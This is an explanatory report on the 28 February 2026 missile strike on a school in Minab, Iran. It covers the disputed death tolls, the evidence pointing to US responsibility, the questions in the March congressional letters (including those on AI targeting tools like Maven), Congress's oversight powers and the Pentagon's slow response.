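# US congressional demands for answers on the Minab school strike

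## What happened at Minab, and what can Congress make the Pentagon disclose?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That morning missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a small city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon said within days that it was investigating. In March, 121 members of the House of Representatives and 46 senators wrote to ask who struck the school, why, and whether artificial intelligence helped to choose it. By October the Pentagon had neither published its findings nor publicly accepted responsibility.

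### The school and the base next door

More than 30 Iranian schools share the name Shajareh Tayyebeh, Farsi for "Good Tree". According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), they serve families with ties to the state, especially to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The Minab school also took local children, many of them from the Sunni Baluch minority.

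The Minab school taught both boys and girls, though most accounts call it a girls' school. Boys used the ground floor and girls the floor above, and they had separate yards. Hazrati (2026), reporting for the Iranian newspaper Etemad, gave the enrollment as 186 boys, 174 girls and 43 preschoolers. The "girls' school" label caused confusion early on. Iran segregates its schools by sex, and IranWire, a news site that covers Iran from abroad, pointed out that no official had explained why so many boys were on the lists of the dead.

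The school stood at the edge of a compound belonging to the IRGC navy's Asif Missile Brigade, which is responsible for coastal defense, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The building had once been part of that base. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years and dated its separation from the base to between February and September 2016. In those months an inner wall went up, a street entrance with no security post appeared, and two watchtowers near the school came down. By August 2017 the yard had a soccer pitch.

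It is less clear how much of the rest of the compound was still military. Human Rights Watch could not tell what its various sections were for, and one of them held a medical clinic. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Given the wall between the school and the compound, "next to" would be more accurate than "on". Amnesty measured 74 meters from the school to the nearest building that the attackers targeted. Amnesty also faults Iran for putting a school there, since the laws of war oblige a government to keep civilians away from military sites where it can.

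### The morning of 28 February

The first strikes on Iran landed at about 9:45 a.m. local time on a Saturday, which is a school day there. Staff at the school in Minab decided to send the children home and began phoning parents. The calls started at about 10 a.m. according to Amnesty, but closer to 11 according to the parents Hazrati interviewed. A satellite image from 10:23 shows the school undamaged.

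Early reports put the strike at 10:45, the time given by the provincial governor, but later work puts it at about 11:20. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructs attacks from imagery, described the sequence in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026). Nine strikes hit the area within a minute and a half. The first fell 130 meters from the school, and a nine-year-old boy playing in the yard ran into his classroom for safety. The fourth hit the school about ten seconds later, and the boy was among the dead.

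The number of missiles that hit the building is still disputed. The Associated Press could not verify a number. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war, says at least two struck the school and an adjacent pharmacy, and Iran's education ministry says three. Witnesses also disagree about how much time passed between the first two missiles. A teacher who survived remembered less than a minute, while a Red Crescent doctor said that the principal had time to move pupils into the prayer room and telephone their parents before the second missile hit that room.

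The neighborhood came under attack again in the afternoon. Moafi says this second wave came while families and rescuers were at the site, and after around 1:45 p.m., when Iranian news channels began reporting a strike on a girls' school.

### Why the death tolls differ

The death toll is at least 168 in the Senate letter and at least 175 in the House letter. A later itemized count is 156. All three numbers come from Iranian officials or state media, on different dates.

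State media first reported five dead, then 24, 40, 53, 65 and 85, and the official count reached 108 by that evening, according to Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026). It stood at 165 when the search ended the next day and at 168 by 4 March. A figure of 175 also circulated in those weeks, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* attributed it to Iranian officials. Both March letters therefore used figures that were current at the time.

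On 9 April Minab's prosecutor cut the death toll from 168 to 156, citing "detailed investigations". His list has 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and the six-month fetus of a pregnant teacher. Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026) reported that state television gave a figure of 155 later that month. That figure came from the same list without the fetus.

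The number of children hardly changed during this time. An early handwritten list from the Minab governor had 44 boys and 76 girls, the judiciary's news agency gave 66 boys and 54 girls on 3 March, and the prosecutor's April figures were 73 boys and 47 girls. Each count adds up to 120. Officials seem to have known how many pupils were missing well before they could identify the remains. This is plausible, since a spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said that about 40 percent of the bodies were unidentifiable at first. Some double counting of adults may explain the higher early totals, though no Iranian official has said so.

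None of these figures comes from an outside count. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign reporters out, and neither Human Rights Watch nor Amnesty could confirm the toll in March. The closest to an independent check is Airwars' list of names, compiled from family testimony, local media and other open sources. Its entry first gives a minimum of 157 dead, including 123 children, then gives 152 dead, including 117 children, when it leaves out names that only the prosecutor supplied. An Associated Press report from Minab, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in September, puts the number of children killed at around 120.

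So the best-documented death toll is 156, including about 120 children, and 175 is probably too high. House members still used 175 in a letter of 8 October, alongside the figure of 120 children (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). Those two figures would mean 55 dead adults, but the itemized list has 35.

### How the strike came to be attributed to the United States

The strike's location is part of the case that the United States was responsible. Neither the United States nor Israel has claimed the strike, but the Israeli military told Human Rights Watch that it knew of no Israeli strikes in the area, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that the US Navy had fired Tomahawk cruise missiles in southern Iran that day. Arms researcher Jeffrey Lewis said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026) that the further south and east in Iran a strike falls, the more likely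 it is to be American.

Amnesty verified a video of a missile, very likely a Tomahawk, coming down on the compound, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. But the missile in the video hit the base, not the school. Iranian state media also published photographs of Tomahawk fragments, but Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* acknowledges that nobody has confirmed where they came from.

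An initial internal military inquiry found US forces likely responsible for the strike, although the public knows of this finding only through unnamed officials. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) notes that Reuters reported the finding on 5 March. President Donald Trump disputes it. "I don't think it was us," he said in June, on the grounds that missiles had been "flying all over the place". A stray missile would not easily explain the damage. Human Rights Watch found at least eight separate structures hit directly, several through small round holes in the roof, the pattern that accurate guided weapons leave. American responsibility is about as well established as it can be without the Pentagon's report. It is less clear why the school was a target at all, though anonymous officials have mostly blamed out-of-date intelligence.

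### Maven and civilian harm mitigation

The Maven Smart System, which comes up throughout the dispute, is Palantir software that merges satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture and helps commanders find, rank and assign targets. It is a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or recommends and a person decides. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates it. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US forces relied on Maven throughout Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran, but that it is unclear whether AI had any part in the school strike.

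Civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR) is the Pentagon's term for the policies, staff and procedures it uses to try to prevent, investigate and answer for harm to civilians. This work includes knowing where schools are located.

### What Congress can compel

The US Constitution does not mention congressional oversight, but the Supreme Court has inferred a power to investigate from the power to legislate. The power to investigate belongs to each chamber and to the committees that act for it. An individual member cannot use it alone, and neither can 121 members acting together if they are not a majority of the House or of one of its committees.

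Any member of Congress can send the Pentagon a letter on any subject, with any deadline, and the Pentagon breaks no law by ignoring it. In 2017, during Trump's first term, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, cannot conduct oversight unless a chamber or committee authorizes them, and that agencies may use their discretion in answering. One exception is a 1928 statute that says an agency "shall" hand over information when any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, ask for it. Administrations of both parties have resisted the statute. The Supreme Court took up a case about it in 2023, but the lawmakers dropped their suit before the justices could rule.

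A briefing is also voluntary. The Pentagon decides whom to send and how much they will say, and its briefings are often classified, so members may learn a good deal that they are not free to pass on. Departments seldom refuse the chair of a committee that writes their budget, but they can stall members of the minority much more easily.

Hearings are more often public, and the committee chair picks the subject, the date and most of the witnesses. Minority members can ask questions, and House rules let them call their own witnesses for at least one day, but invited witnesses don't have to come. Those who do come may not answer the questions. When Cooper appeared in May, he told lawmakers that the investigation was "complex".

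The tool that binds is the subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. A committee issues one by majority vote, or through its chair if the committee's rules delegate the power, so the minority cannot issue one on its own. Even then, enforcement against the executive branch is slow and uncertain:

- The full chamber can vote to hold an official in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. The prosecutor works for the Justice Department, which does not usually charge officials who withheld material on the president's instructions.
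- The House can sue. It subpoenaed Don McGahn, the former White House counsel, in April 2019 and got an interview in June 2021. The statute that lets the Senate sue over its subpoenas exempts executive officials acting in their official capacity.
- Either chamber can in theory arrest the person. Neither has done so since the 1930s.

Congress can also write a binding reporting requirement into law, typically in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill it passes each year. A 2017 provision ordered an annual report on civilian casualties from US operations. Passing such a requirement takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Departments often miss reporting deadlines and courts rarely step in, so lawmakers who are serious about getting a report make some funding depend on it. The NDAA for fiscal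 year 2026 withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on alleged drug boats.

Republicans controlled both chambers and chaired every committee in March 2026, while the signers of the two letters were in the minority. The signers could request answers, publicize their requests and raise the matter at any hearing a chair called, but they needed Republican votes to compel the Pentagon to reply. A few might have been enough on a closely divided committee. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also wanted answers. He told the Associated Press in the summer that Congress had not received enough information about the bombing and that he expected a full report.

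## What did the March 2026 letters ask, and who signed them?

Six senior Democratic senators said in a statement on 8 March that the reports from Minab had horrified them (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Coons, Schatz, Murray, Shaheen, Reed, Warner Statement on Iran School Strike*, 2026). All six then signed the 11 March letter to Hegseth, which asked questions and set a deadline. House Democrats sent a longer letter on 12 March.

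Because the letters were a day apart, their signers had different information. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The senators cite only press reports from the week before, while the House members cite the new finding and its explanation that the targeting data was outdated.

### Counting the signatures

The Office of Senator Peters (2026) posted the Senate letter in full. It has 46 signatures, from 44 Democrats and the two independents who sit with them, Bernie Sanders and Angus King. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists five leading senators (Warren, Chris Van Hollen, Tim Kaine, Brian Schatz and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer) "and 41 colleagues", also 46 in total.

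The House letter has 121 signatures, all from Democrats, in the copy from the Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026). Jacobs, of California, led it with Yassamin Ansari of Arizona and Jason Crow of Colorado. One signer, Eleanor Holmes Norton, is the District of Columbia's delegate and has no vote on the House floor. Adding 46 and 121 gives 167, so "more than 160 members of Congress" is accurate with or without Norton.

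Press counts of the signers are less reliable. AURN's *Senate Democrats Press Pentagon After Reports of Deadly School Strike in Iran* gives 47 Democratic senators, but that is the size of the whole caucus, including the one member who refused to sign. The New Arab's *US lawmakers demand answers over bombing of Iranian girls school* (2026) gives "around 40", which is too low. The Associated Press report in the Altoona Mirror, *Senators demand answers in school strike* (2026), gives "more than 45", which is correct but imprecise. For the House, The National counted 120 Democrats. It probably left out Representative Jason Crow, since his office's *Crow, 120 Members Demand Answers on School Strike in Iran* (2026) reports that he led 120 others.

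Some reports also count the two letters as several, because members' offices announced them on different days and in their own members' names. On 16 March, the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Luján Press Trump Administration for Answers on School Bombing* (2026) announced the joint letter of 11 March as a letter from New Mexico's two senators. IANS's *Democratic US lawmakers demand probe into Iran school strike* describes a letter from Representative Gabe Vasquez, also of New Mexico, and then, "separately", the one from Crow and more than 120 colleagues. These are almost certainly the same letter, since the passages quoted from the Vasquez letter match the joint House letter word for word and Vasquez is among its 121 signers.

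Representative Hillary Scholten of Michigan wrote alone to ask for a full briefing to Congress on the intelligence behind the target and on any role for "automated or AI-enabled targeting systems", according to her office's *Rep. Scholten Demands Immediate Answers from Secretary Hegseth on U.S. Military Strikes* (2026). Her name is not on the joint letter, nor are those of the three top House Democrats, Hakeem Jeffries, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar. As her own letter shows, a name missing from the joint letter does not necessarily mean disagreement with it.

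### The questions side by side

The senators asked six numbered questions and wanted answers by 18 March. The House members asked ten and gave Hegseth until 20 March. The senators copied the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, while the House members copied Admiral Cooper at CENTCOM.

| Subject | Senate letter, 11 March | House letter, 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Did US forces conduct the strikes? If not, did the United States help plan, coordinate or support them? | Did US forces carry out the strikes? |
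| Intended target | What was the target, and what led to the "errant strike"? What analysis did the military do of the building's purpose, and when? | What was the target, and why did the military decide to strike? |
| Weapon and authorization | Which weapons and systems? At what command level did approval come? | No question |
| Legal review | Why did the military conclude that civilian harm would not be excessive? What procedures prevent war crimes? | Will the Pentagon investigate the strikes as a possible war crime? |
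| No-strike list | Did one exist before operations began? | No question by that name; asks about precautions in general |
| AI | Did these strikes involve AI tools? How does the campaign use them, and what are the written procedures for checking AI-generated targets? | Did AI, including Maven, identify the school? If so, did a human verify the target? |
| Civilian-harm staff | What part do they play in targeting at CENTCOM, and how has it made up for lost resources? | How many are there, and will the Pentagon send more? |
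| Publication of findings | A demand in the text, not a numbered question | A demand in the text, not a numbered question |

A yes-or-no answer on responsibility would put on the record what only unnamed officials have said so far. The senators' follow-up question about planning and support matters because the United States and Israel fought this war together. Without it, the Pentagon could simply answer "no" even if Americans had given Israel the coordinates.

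The question about the target covers several possible failures. Planners may have mistaken the school for part of the base and aimed at it. They may have aimed at a neighboring building and missed, or a malfunction or enemy interference may have thrown the missile off course. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) lists all of these as questions an inquiry should settle. Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, also wants to know whether anyone had doubts about the building and whether those doubts reached the people who approved the attack. The senators' word "errant" suggests a miss, whereas sending an accurate missile to the wrong building would be an earlier mistake, made by different people.

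The most useful question in either letter may be the senators' short one about when the military completed its analysis of what the building was for. The senators say a wall had separated the school from the base since at least 2016. If the analysis was older than the wall, that would suggest nobody had properly looked again in about ten years, while a later analysis would mean that somebody had looked and missed the schoolyard.

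Only the senators asked about weapons and the level of approval. The name of the weapon would settle the argument over the Tomahawk, and the level of approval bears on whether anyone could face discipline. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander share the duty to verify a target. It describes dereliction of duty, an offense under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, as the most realistic charge. That charge requires showing that a particular person neglected a duty, which an investigator can't do without knowing who approved what.

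Neither group asked whether anyone looked at the effect of the first missile before the next ones arrived. Just Security says this matters because the laws of war require "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an attack. If nine strikes landed within a minute and a half, as Forensic Architecture's reconstruction indicates, there was hardly time to reassess. Planners may have fixed the whole sequence in advance.

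On the law, the senators asked about proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Even a full answer could be unhelpful. As Just Security points out, a planner who honestly believed the building was an empty military facility would have expected few civilian deaths and judged the attack proportionate. That judgment would have been worthless because it relied on a false assumption. Boothby improves on the question by asking whether the military prepared an estimate of collateral damage, whether the estimate supported going ahead and, if it did, why it proved wrong.

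The House members asked whether the Pentagon would investigate a possible war crime. Boothby and Just Security agree that the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so a mistake based on old intelligence would probably not qualify. A finding of "no war crime" would therefore not settle whether the strike broke the laws of war or whether someone was negligent. Boothby also asks why Iran had a school in that spot, a question neither group of lawmakers raised.

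A no-strike list is a register of places that the military must not attack without special grounds, such as schools and hospitals. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), staff identify and nominate protected sites, verify and maintain the list, distribute it, and record changes in a site's status. If the Minab school was missing from the list, the failure came at the start of that procedure. If it was on the list, someone failed to check the target against it, or overrode it. The senators asked only whether a list existed before the war, so the Pentagon could truthfully say yes without revealing anything about Minab.

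The questions about staff follow from cuts that both letters criticize. The House members asked how many people work on civilian harm in Operation Epic Fury. They also asked about "red-teaming", in which assigned staff argue against a proposed target, and about "civilian environment teams", which study where civilians live and gather. Full answers would show whether anyone responsible for identifying schools had looked at this target. Three other House questions covered what the military would do for victims, whether Iranians could report harm in Persian or Kurdish, and how the Pentagon was coordinating civilian protection with Israel.

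A deadline of about a week was unrealistic for some of the questions, since no serious inquiry could have established in that time who chose the target and why. Boothby, who wants the findings made public, accepts that an inquiry might have to pause to avoid prejudicing a prosecution. But much of what the lawmakers wanted needed no investigation, because the Pentagon already knew how many civilian-harm staff it had, whether it had a no-strike list, and what its rules for checking AI output were.

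### The AI questions

The letters went out about a week after reports began circulating that the military was using AI to pick targets in Iran. The senators cited a Washington Post article on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while the House members named Maven. The National described the House letter as a question about Palantir's tools, though the word "Palantir" does not appear in it.

In its third question, the House letter asks what role AI had in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence, and making legal determinations" across the campaign, and at what point a human reviewed the AI's work. It also asks whether the Pentagon used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human verified that the target was accurate.

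The word "identify" matters because the Pentagon could truthfully say that Maven did not identify the school if the building had carried a military label in a database for years and Maven only displayed it, moved it up a list or matched it with a missile. That answer would hide Maven's role in the strike. Just Security suggests that software that took in old target labels without checking them would not have created the error, but could have passed it along and made it seem more reliable than it was. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped choose weapons as well as targets during the campaign, and choosing a weapon is also different from identifying a target.

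The senators' wording is harder to evade. They asked whether "AI tools" were part of "planning or executing these strikes", which would cover ranking a target and assigning a weapon to it.

The House letter gives the Pentagon another way to avoid answering, because its question about human verification begins with "if so". If the Pentagon answered that AI had not identified the school, it would not have to say whether a person had checked the target at all. Such a check matters just as much without AI. Just Security recalls the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which happened before Maven existed and was reportedly the result of an outdated map.

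The senators asked about verification in general, requesting a copy of any procedures that service members use "to verify AI-generated targets and recommend them for execution". This is probably the strongest AI request in either letter, because an official can more easily be vague in a written answer than in an existing set of instructions. The procedures would show whether the person checking a target must look at recent imagery or may accept the database entry, how many people have to agree, and whether any of them must use a source that the software did not supply. They might well be classified, though senators can read classified papers. They would also establish only what was supposed to happen, which may not be what happened on the morning of 28 February. Finding that out requires an answer to the House members' question about this particular target.

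Officials usually answered such worries by saying that a human makes the decision. On the day of the Senate letter, Admiral Cooper wrote on X that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that the Georgetown research center CSET quotes. Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS for *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that there was never a case without a human in the loop. Both statements may be true, but the lawmakers were asking what that person checks before deciding. That is a fair question given the number of targets. In May testimony about the Pentagon's AI work, Stanley (2026) said that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks.

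The committee in charge, House Armed Services, did not already have the answers either. Its chair, Alabama Republican Mike Rogers, told NOTUS that he lacked the "fidelity" to know whether a person approved every strike. "My plate is full already," he said. "I'm not looking for detail like that." Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, who signed the House letter, said that Congress needed far more information and that he would push for classified briefings.

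Neither list includes a question about who maintains the targeting database, how often anyone reviews its entries, or how its contents reach Maven. The House members mention outdated targeting data in their opening paragraph, but they don't ask how it became outdated in any of their ten questions. Scholten came closer in her own letter by asking about the intelligence used to identify the target.

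### Why Fetterman declined

John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only member of the Senate Democratic caucus who did not sign. He wrote to Reuters that "everyone agrees on performing a full investigation" (*US Senate Democrats demand answers on strike targeting Iran girls school*, Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, 2026), and a spokesperson said he supported one whether or not his name was on a letter.

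Fetterman gave his reasons for not signing on CNN the same evening, as transcribed in Mediaite's *Kaitlan Collins Asks Fetterman Why He’s the Only Democratic Senator Who Didn’t*. He supports the war and objected to colleagues calling it a "war of choice". He said that parts of the media cared more about this strike than about Iran's killing of its own protesters. He also thought the letter had been "rendered moot" because the Pentagon had by then agreed that it was behind the strike.

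The objection about the war is reasonable. The second sentence of the Senate letter calls the conflict "a war of choice without Congressional authorization", and a senator who believes the opposite could hardly sign it. The senators could have asked all six of their questions without that description.

The claim that the letter was moot is wrong, because the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility. Its spokesperson said that day that the "incident is under investigation", News From The States reported. Even a full public admission would have answered only the letter's first question, leaving the intended target, the approval, the legal analysis and the use of AI unexplained. Fetterman did tell CNN that the Pentagon should acknowledge the strike if it was responsible, and that an apology would be appropriate.

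### What Republicans said

No Republican signed either letter, though several had said before the letters went out that they wanted answers about the strike.

John Kennedy of Louisiana, a conservative Republican, went furthest, publicly apologizing for the strike while the president was still saying he did not know who was responsible. "It was terrible. We made a mistake," Kennedy told NBC on 9 March, according to Mediaite's *‘It’s Important’*. He was more careful about the evidence on CNN, according to The National's *A terrible mistake* (2026). He said that the investigation might prove him wrong and that he hoped it would, but that he was "not going to hide behind that". He was sure the strike was unintentional.

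Others wanted the facts and were willing to wait for the Pentagon to supply them. Todd Young of Indiana told Everett (2026), in *Republicans pledge scrutiny of Iran school strike*, that "we should learn everything we can about it" and predicted that lawmakers would ask "probing questions". Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said the administration should find out what happened and, if it knew whose fault it was, admit it. NOTUS's *Republicans Want Answers on Iran School Strike* reports that Josh Hawley of Missouri called the investigation the right thing to do and was awaiting the results. Mike Rounds wanted a "complete report", preferably in a classified setting, where he said he would learn more.

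James Lankford of Oklahoma gave NOTUS the fullest argument against doing more in public. He called the questions "reasonable" and had his own: "Was that the target? Was it an errant missile?" But he opposed a public hearing that accused American troops of shooting at schoolgirls while those troops were still fighting. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina rejected both public hearings and an independent investigation. "I'm not taking the Iranian bait," he said, adding that if the strike was a mistake, "these things happen in war." John Hoeven of North Dakota expected more public hearings and wanted them to take account of the troops' safety.

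Lankford's point about timing is a serious argument against a televised hearing but a weaker one against a letter, which the Pentagon could have answered in private. The politics of the war probably explain more. A week earlier, every member of the Senate Democratic caucus except Fetterman had voted to stop the air campaign, but Republicans had blocked the resolution. The same 46 Democrats and independents signed the Senate letter, and they opened it by restating their opposition to the war. The House letter describes Trump's attitude to international law as "lawless", though it does not call the conflict a war of choice. Few Republicans were likely to sign either letter, whatever they thought about Minab.

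In a 27 March letter posted by the Office of Senator Warnock (2026), Democrats asked Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, for a bipartisan investigation with a public hearing. Republicans lost patience only after the deadlines in the March letters had passed. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) reported that by June the Senate's draft NDAA would withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details of the bombing.

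## How has the Pentagon responded?

CENTCOM gave the first American statement on Minab on 1 March, the day after the strike. Captain Tim Hawkins said the command knew of reports of civilian harm and was "looking into them". In November the Pentagon's public position was still much the same, although by then a general had reportedly investigated the strike and submitted a report.

### What officials said in March

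"All I can say is that we're investigating that," Defense Secretary Hegseth told a BBC reporter who asked about the school on 4 March, according to the transcript Iran Watch posted as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. When another reporter pointed out that several days had passed and asked whose munition it was, Hegseth repeated that the Pentagon was investigating and added that the United States never targets civilians. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that the United States would not deliberately target a school. Both men were talking about intent, so neither denied that an American missile had hit the school by mistake.

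On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran for the strike, on the grounds that Iranian munitions are inaccurate. By then the military at least suspected otherwise. Hawkins later said that an initial review had finished on 6 March and that Admiral Cooper had ordered a full investigation on 7 March, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*.

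Trump's claim that Iran was responsible may have come from US intelligence. In *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, Lowell traces it to an early CIA assessment that the missile might be Iranian. Lowell's two unnamed sources say the assessment was discredited almost immediately. Trump stood by the claim anyway, and on 9 March he falsely added that Iran has Tomahawk missiles.

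Hegseth did not back Trump up. He told reporters on 10 March that "open source is not the place to determine" what had happened, meaning the videos and satellite images that journalists were studying. According to the transcript in Small Wars Journal, reporters shouted to ask whether he would hold anyone accountable if the strike proved to be American, and he moved on to another question. The same day Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said that Trump had a right to his opinions but would "accept the conclusion" of the investigation. A day later, when CNN asked Trump about the preliminary finding of American responsibility and whether he accepted responsibility, he said, "I don't know about that."

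Hegseth announced the full investigation at a briefing on 13 March, six days after Cooper had ordered it. A general from outside CENTCOM would lead it and take "as long as necessary". "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it, absolutely," Hegseth said, according to Iran Watch's transcript (2026). The announcement came close to an admission of US responsibility, since the Pentagon does not usually investigate other countries' strikes, as The Spokesman-Review pointed out. But when a reporter followed up, Hegseth said, "An investigation is an investigation. It doesn't mean anything other than that."

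Trump has since made conflicting statements. He has said that "mistakes are made", that nobody did it on purpose and that he would accept the findings. On 24 June he again doubted that the missile was American. In a Fox News interview in July he said old intelligence or an American error might be to blame, but suggested that imagery of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". He added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." If he meant that, it undermines Leavitt's promise that Trump would accept the conclusion.

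### The stages of the inquiry

After a notable strike, the US military normally assesses battle damage in three phases. The first two cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target and how much damage it did. Analysts finished both within a week of the Minab strike, and their work indicated that the United States was responsible, according to three unnamed sources in Cohen's CNN report of 16 July, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The timing suggests that this work may be the initial review that Hawkins said was complete on 6 March, though no official has publicly said so.

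Cooper then ordered a different kind of investigation. Three US officials told Reuters that the military calls it a "15-6" internally, after Army Regulation 15-6. This is an administrative inquiry in which an officer gathers evidence and reports what happened. Its findings can be a basis for discipline, but it is not a criminal trial. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) quoted an unnamed official who expected it to last months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Investigators in such cases also review radio transmissions and targeting data.

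Bringing in a general from elsewhere was a sensible precaution, because Cooper and his staff could be among those at fault. But it protects only the investigation, not the review of its findings. A 15-6 report goes to the authority that ordered the investigation, or to a more senior one, who can approve the findings, change them or ask for more work. Cooper ordered this investigation and also ran the air campaign. The Pentagon has not named the general.

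The general reportedly submitted the report in April, but Senator Gallego's office said in July that senior military officials were still reviewing it. A US official confirmed to Cohen that the findings had reached CENTCOM in April. The official said CENTCOM needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This explanation for the delay is plausible, given the leaked accounts of out-of-date intelligence, but an embarrassed command could give the same one. Outsiders can't tell whether it is the real reason without seeing the report.

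As of early July, nobody had ordered the third phase of the damage assessment, so it had not begun. In that phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources said the lack of a third phase was unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

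The US official said the Pentagon meant the independent investigation to replace the third phase, because the strike needed scrutiny from people with no connection to the agencies involved. This argument has some merit. In a July letter to Hegseth posted by Senator Kaine's office (2026), Kaine attributes the outdated information to the DIA itself, so the agency would have been reviewing its own mistake. But one of Cohen's sources pointed out that a DIA review would only have supplied evidence, without deciding who was at fault, and that both inquiries could have run at the same time. An investigator could have used the DIA's work and still discounted its view of its own conduct.

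The sources suspect a different motive. In 2025 a third-phase DIA assessment found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, contrary to what Trump had said. The assessment leaked, the White House was furious, and the DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, was later fired. According to the sources, leaders at the Pentagon and CENTCOM did not want a repeat. Kruse's firing would give officials a reason to be cautious, but the link to Minab rests on unnamed sources' accounts of what those leaders were thinking.

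A more practical complaint is that CENTCOM "locked down" the interviews with service members and let only a handful of officers see them. American forces were still striking Iran in July, and if the interviews showed how planners had failed to identify a school, officers choosing the next targets could have used them to avoid the same mistake.

### What came back by each deadline

Hegseth's announcement came after the senators' letter and before their 18 March deadline. It nominally met one of their demands, since he promised an investigation and said he would share the result, but it answered none of their six numbered questions. No written reply is publicly known, and by 27 March Democrats were asking the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee to open his own investigation.

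The House members' deadline of 20 March also passed, and no written reply has become public. In June, Roth wrote in *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing, Fears Grow* that the Pentagon had still produced no answers. An article republished that month by Reader Supported News quoted the House letter's questions about Maven as ones the investigation might still address, and reported that the findings might never be made public.

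Lawmakers did get testimony, starting about six weeks after the deadlines. Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee on 29 April that the strike remained under investigation. The next day, Senator Rounds asked him whether the Pentagon still had the resources to protect civilians. Hegseth replied that it had "every resource necessary", according to PBS. His answer did not include the number of people who worked on civilian harm in the Iran campaign, which the House letter had requested.

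At a House committee hearing on 19 May, Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, complained to Cooper that 80 days had gone by with "endless stalling". According to Common Dreams, Smith said the military had "quickly acknowledged" such mistakes in the past, even when it needed to investigate further. He asked Cooper to accept responsibility on the spot. Cooper referred him to the investigation, which Smith took as a no.

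Cooper gave some ground later in the hearing. He said that the investigation was "coming to the end" and that "transparency is important" (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). He also agreed to publish an unclassified version of the findings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). This is the firmest commitment any official has made, but he gave no date. If the April reports are right, his headquarters already had the document.

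The Democratic senators who wrote to Hegseth and Cooper on 13 July set the third deadline, 20 July. In their letter, posted by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they requested the "complete and unredacted investigation" for Congress and an unclassified version for the public. The Pentagon responded through the press. An official told Stewart and Ali on 13 July that the investigation was ongoing and there were no updates, and CNN received a similar response later that week. Reporters had few chances to press for more. On the day of the deadline, U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Wartime Pentagon goes two-plus months without media briefing* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not held a formal news conference since 5 May.

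Kaine sent Hegseth the letter about target lists four days after the deadline. Its account of the error relies on public reporting and on what US officials had said, which suggests that Kaine did not have the investigation's findings. That is not conclusive, because a senator who had read a classified report could not quote it in an open letter.

No classified briefing has come to light in connection with any of the three deadlines, but one could have taken place without public notice. Rounds complained in the summer that Congress had not received enough information, which may mean that some members had received some. Members had not received the report by mid-July.

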